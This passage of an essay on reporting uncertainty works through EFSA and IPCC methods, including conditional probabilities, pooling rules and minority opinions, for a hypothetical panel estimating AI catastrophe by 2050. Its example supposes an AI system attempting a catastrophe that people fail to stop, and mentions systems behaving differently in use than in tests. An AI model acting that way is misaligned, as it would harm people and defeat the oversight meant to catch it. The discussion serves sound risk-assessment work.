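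Suppose its members agree on the ranges in the table. Because the range for each claim assumes that the earlier claims are true, the panel can multiply them:

- lowest probability: 0.66 × 0.33 × 0.10 = 2.2%
- highest probability: 0.90 × 0.66 × 0.33 = 19.6%

The panel reports a probability of about 2–20%. This range overlaps three rows in EFSA's table, from "extremely unlikely" to "unlikely", so the panel would do better to give the figures without a verbal label. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider giving both sides of a probability, so the panel could add that there is an 80–98% chance that no such catastrophe happens.

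The multiplication would be wrong if the members had judged each claim by itself, for instance by asking whether the defences of 2050 would be too weak to stop an attempt, regardless of whether any AI system ever makes one. If they chose the same three ranges for these separate claims but didn't know how the claims were related, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from zero to 33%. It can't be higher than the probability of the least probable claim, which is at most 33%. It could be zero because the claims' chances of being false could be as high as 34%, 67% and 90%, which add up to more than 100%.

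The result is 0–33%, the range the IPCC calls "unlikely". The panel narrows this to 2–20% without new evidence by asking its members to judge each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

Benford and colleagues also give a rule for events that can happen in more than one way. Suppose the government wants to include people who use AI as a weapon, and the panel puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 1–5%. The chance that at least one of the two catastrophes happens can't be lower than the chance of the more probable one or higher than the sum of their chances. The range for the wider question is therefore about 2–25%, however the two risks are related.

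The panel can also find out which claim contributes most to the uncertainty. In their melamine example, Benford and colleagues moved one input at a time from its lowest to its highest plausible value. The concentration of melamine in the milk powder and the amount of chocolate a child ate each changed the estimated exposure by about 100% of its central value. The child's weight changed it by 17%, and the share of milk powder in the chocolate by 7%. Researchers would have to study the melamine concentration and chocolate consumption to reduce the uncertainty.

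Suppose the panel in the AI example could replace one of its ranges with the midpoint. Doing this for capability would narrow the overall range from 2–20% to 3–17%, while doing it for failure would narrow it to 5–13%. More research on whether people could stop an AI system would therefore help this panel more than a better forecast of AI progress.

### What the range leaves out

The panel would have to list the doubts it could not include in its 2–20%, together with the assumption it made about each:

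- Governments might agree to stop developing the most capable systems. The panel assumes that they won't before 2050.
- AI systems might behave differently in use than in tests. The panel assumes that test results are a fair guide.
- An AI system might make a smaller attempt first, which would warn people. The panel assumes that it doesn't.

The 2–20% range is therefore a conditional conclusion. EFSA would press the panel to quantify these doubts if it could, though sometimes this makes little difference. If the members put the chance of an agreement that removes the risk entirely at no more than 20%, the bottom of their range would fall from 2.2% to about 1.8% (0.8 × 2.2%), and the top would stay the same.

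Other doubts may be too large to quantify, and readers can easily miss them beside a confident figure. EFSA's 2024 opinion on polychlorinated naphthalenes, industrial chemicals that persist in the environment and get into food, is a real example. In *Risks for animal and human health*, Schrenk, Bignami and colleagues (2024) concluded with at least 99% certainty that people's intake of the best-studied group of these chemicals is not a health concern. But they had too little data to judge whether the chemicals damage DNA, or to put any useful number on that doubt. They reported this in the abstract, as EFSA's rules require, but someone who quotes only the 99% would leave it out.

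### When the panel has two camps

So far the panel members have agreed on three ranges. Now suppose that half of them are sceptics who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5%, and the other half are worried and put it at 20%. This gap is narrower than the one between the groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise.

The average of the two figures is about 10%. They can also be pooled by taking the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for 20% and about 0.005 for 0.5%. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives about 0.035, which corresponds to a probability of 3.4%.

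People take the geometric mean of odds because the geometric mean of probabilities gives inconsistent answers. If two estimates of the probability of catastrophe are 0.5% and 20%, their geometric mean is 3.2%. The corresponding probabilities of no catastrophe are 99.5% and 80%, and their geometric mean is 89.2%. The two means should add up to 100%, but they add up to 92.4%.

No member of the panel believes the average, 10%, or the geometric mean, 3.4%, and the two can lead to opposite decisions. With the 5% threshold from the earlier example, a regulator would pay for the precaution if she used the average but not if she used the geometric mean. The two measures also respond differently when one camp changes its figure.

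| | Average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics 0.5%, worried 20% | 10.3% | 3.4% |
| Sceptics 0.005%, worried 20% | 10.0% | 0.35% |
| Sceptics 0.5%, worried 40% | 20.3% | 5.5% |

If a panel averages its members' probabilities, the sceptics can divide their figure by a hundred and hardly change the result, while the worried camp can roughly double the result by doubling its own figure. If the panel takes the geometric mean, the sceptics can cut the result to a tenth by claiming to be nearly certain that no catastrophe will happen. The panel should therefore choose its rule for combining figures before anyone gives one.

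Taking the median doesn't avoid the problem. In a panel of six sceptics and five worried members, the median is 0.5%. If one sceptic changes sides, it becomes 20%.

It also matters when the panel does the pooling. Suppose the two camps reach their figures as follows:

| | Capability | Attempt | Failure | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Worried members | 90% | 45% | 50% | 20% |
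| Average for each claim | 70% | 27.5% | 30% | 5.8% |

If the panel averages the probabilities for each claim and then multiplies the averages, it gets 5.8% instead of 10%. The result is lower because the worried members give higher figures for all three claims, and averaging claim by claim ignores this correlation. For example, it combines the worried members' view of capability with the sceptics' view of attempts, though nobody holds both views.

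The average of the final figures is easier to defend if a regulator thinks each camp is equally likely to have the right figure. Her probability is then half of 0.5% plus half of 20%, or about 10%. But that is her judgment about the experts, and the panel can't make it by counting its members.

### Three ways to report the disagreement

The European Union's food law and EFSA's procedures allow for disagreement among experts. Benford and colleagues consider it legitimate for members of a group to judge the same question differently, and they treat any differences that remain after discussion as part of the group's uncertainty. They write that "consensus should not imply compromise", and that the differences can be reported within the uncertainty analysis or as a minority opinion.

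A minority opinion works well when one or two members disagree with the rest. In an evenly divided panel, somebody has to decide which camp is the minority. If 11 members are sceptical and 9 are worried, the main text reports 0.5% and the 20% appears in a dissent, where most readers would not see it. If two sceptics change their minds, the figures switch places.

The panel could instead give a range that covers both camps, 0.5–20%, but readers may assume that the experts are all unsure and that the truth probably lies somewhere in the middle. EFSA's definition of a range also doesn't fit this case, because these experts have already worked out their probabilities, and more time wouldn't lead them to agree on one.

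EFSA panels usually look for a consensus range, which can hide large disagreements. For *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, an opinion from February 2026, each expert chose from three levels of certainty (more than 50%, at least 66% and at least 90%), then the group discussed the choices and agreed on one. If the AI panel did this for the claim "no such catastrophe will happen by 2050", the sceptics would be 99.5% certain and the worried members 80% certain. They could all agree on "at least 66%", and the government would not learn that one camp thinks a catastrophe is 40 times as probable as the other does.

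Publishing the individual figures without pooling them avoids these problems, and EFSA has done something similar. For the polychlorinated naphthalenes, three toxicologists disagreed about how much extra safety margin the weak animal data required and proposed factors of 2.5, 5 and 10. Three other experts gave upper limits of 500, 800 and 900 picograms per kilogram of body weight a day for the highest exposure. Schrenk and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine combinations and printed the results under the labels "Expert A", "B" and "C". The margin between exposure and the dose that mattered in the animal study ranged from 28 to 200 times the minimum that the panel needed. All nine results supported the same conclusion, so the panel didn't have to resolve the disagreements.

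The government advised by the AI panel could check in the same way whether both camps' figures lead to the same decision about a precaution. If they don't, the government knows it has to choose between the camps itself. If the panel had given only a pooled figure, the decision would have depended on the pooling rule instead.

A table of individual figures makes it too easy for officials to pick the expert they already agree with, though they can do this with any published disagreement. The panel can make it harder by also publishing each member's reasons and the probabilities for the separate claims.

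### Comparing the formats

The table compares the three answers on what they let readers see and do, and on how someone could misuse them.

| | Grades only | "Unlikely, low confidence" | EFSA range of 2–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can readers see the disagreement? | Yes, but not its size | Not from the words alone | Not from the range alone |
| Can they combine the answer with others? | No | Only as 0–33% | Yes |
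| Can anyone score it later? | No | Barely | Partly, through the separate claims |
| Does it show how far new evidence could move the answer? | "Limited evidence" suggests a long way | "Low confidence" suggests a long way | Yes, if the panel publishes all three claims |
| How might a sceptic misuse it? | Treat "limited evidence" as "no risk" | Quote "unlikely" | Quote "as low as 2%" |
| How might a worried person misuse it? | Quote "could kill" | Treat "low confidence" as a sign of greater danger | Quote "as high as 20%" |

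Only the IPCC's grades show readers directly that the experts disagree, which is an advantage for a question like this one. EFSA's 2–20% could be a range that ten experts all hold, or a compromise reached after long negotiation among experts who hold different ranges.

Any forecast of a single event is hard to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. After a catastrophe, the scores would probably matter to no one. If no catastrophe has happened by 2050, a forecaster who said 20% scores 0.04 and one who said 0.5% scores 0.000025. But both thought there would probably be no catastrophe, so the result is little evidence of which of them understood the risk better.

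The panel can get more useful scores by asking questions with earlier deadlines about its separate claims, such as whether AI systems will have the capability by 2030. "Limited evidence, low agreement" can't be scored because it is compatible with every outcome.

The separate claims also show how far new evidence could move the panel's figure. If it became clear that AI systems already had the capability, the range would rise only from 2–20% to 3–22%. If one of them made an attempt, it would rise to 10–33%. If researchers instead found a method of training AI systems that cut the chance of an attempt to 1–5%, the range would fall to about 0.07–1.5%. A minister who reads an IPCC grade of "limited evidence" learns that the experts may change their minds, but not which discoveries would matter or whether they would raise or lower the risk.

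EFSA's arithmetic can be misused in ways that the IPCC's words can't. A sceptic can make a catastrophe look less probable by splitting the argument into more claims. If the panel added two more, each at 66–90%, the range would fall to about 1–16%. This would be correct if the new claims were real additional conditions, but if they are already part of the old ones, as they often are, the panel has counted the same doubt twice. A worried person can raise the figure by listing more routes to catastrophe. A second, independent route, also at 2–20%, would bring the total to 4–35%. The panel should therefore publish its list of claims and explain why it is neither longer nor shorter, so that others can redo the calculation.

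### A combined form

A panel could combine the strengths of both formats by giving a range, every member's own figure, and the reason the range is wide. For the divided panel, the answer might be:

> The probability of such a catastrophe by 2050 is between 0.5% and 20%. Five members put it near 0.5% and five near 20%, with nobody in between. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems would attempt it and whether people could stop them. If the sceptics adopted only the other members' figures for capability, their estimate would rise to 0.9%.

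This version has no confidence rating, so readers don't have to guess what "low" means. The ends of the range are clearly defined as the lowest and highest figures that anyone on the panel holds. It also fits Duke's finding that readers take better account of confidence when a report explains why the analyst was unsure.

Two proposals for assessing AI systems come close to this form, though neither is about forecasting catastrophe. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving a probability interval, the knowledge behind it and the strength of that knowledge. An evaluator might put the chance that a model gives inaccurate information at between 25% and 50%, which is between the chance of two heads in two coin tosses and the chance of one head in one toss. The statement about knowledge is mainly meant to help other people decide what to do, such as whether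 to collect more data, and a weak rating doesn't mean that the evaluator did a bad job.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) deals with a developer's argument that its AI system is safe enough to release. It recommends that the executives who make the decision see the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the extent of scientific agreement and a numerical level of confidence together, preferably in a picture. It treats confidence as a probability, which the IPCC forbids, but, unlike EFSA, it keeps confidence separate from the forecast. The paper gives the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun have been wrong one day in 20, so she can say that it will be sunny and that she is 95% confident in the forecast. Nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophes, so a panel that copied this part of the method would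 have to invent its confidence figure.

Barrett and colleagues also found that an argument with many parts is hard to trust even when each part looks strong. They tested a small piece of a safety argument with seven parts that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in every part, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. The panel's three claims show that catastrophe is less probable when it depends on several conditions all being met, and the same arithmetic applies to a sceptic's argument that AI is safe because several separate protections will all work.

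### Objections to the combined form

Officials want a single answer, and a panel that reports ten figures doesn't give them one. An official who has to act today will pool the figures herself, probably in her head and without choosing a rule. This is a fair criticism, but she needs to pool them only if they lead to different decisions. If they do, she is choosing whose judgment to trust, and a single figure from the panel would only hide that choice from her.

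A more serious objection is that the spread depends on who is on the panel. The even split in the example may reflect only whom the government invited, and one member who says 99% would stretch the range to 0.5–99%. Pooled figures have the same weakness, but readers are more likely to mistake a list of individual views for a survey of the whole field. The panel can explain how it chose its members, and readers who see all ten figures can tell when one person sets an end of the range, but neither remedy shows which experts should be on the panel.

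Members may also exaggerate when they know their figures will appear in public. If the panel reports an average, an exaggerated figure changes the headline number, but in a list it changes only that member's entry, and the range if it is the highest or lowest. EFSA's anonymous labels would reduce the temptation to impress an audience, but would also make it harder to check who has been right before.

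Some critics would object to any format that combines a range with a judgment of how well supported it is. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* rejects the proposal by Helgeson and colleagues, under which a panel can gain confidence by accepting a wider range. In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply that this trade is legitimate, and they blame the opposition on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that doesn't suit the IPCC's work. They add that they don't require any particular procedure for setting a confidence level, and that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment used a version of the procedure the critique attributes to them.

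The combined form avoids part of this dispute, because its range covers what the members believe and has no confidence level. But each member can still be unsure of her own figure. If the sceptics' 0.5% is a rough guess and they would also accept 3%, the panel should give their ranges as well as their best estimates. This seems to matter, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts' own uncertainty accounts for about half the variation in their forecasts. Adding the ranges would make the answer longer, though, and a minister might read only the first line.
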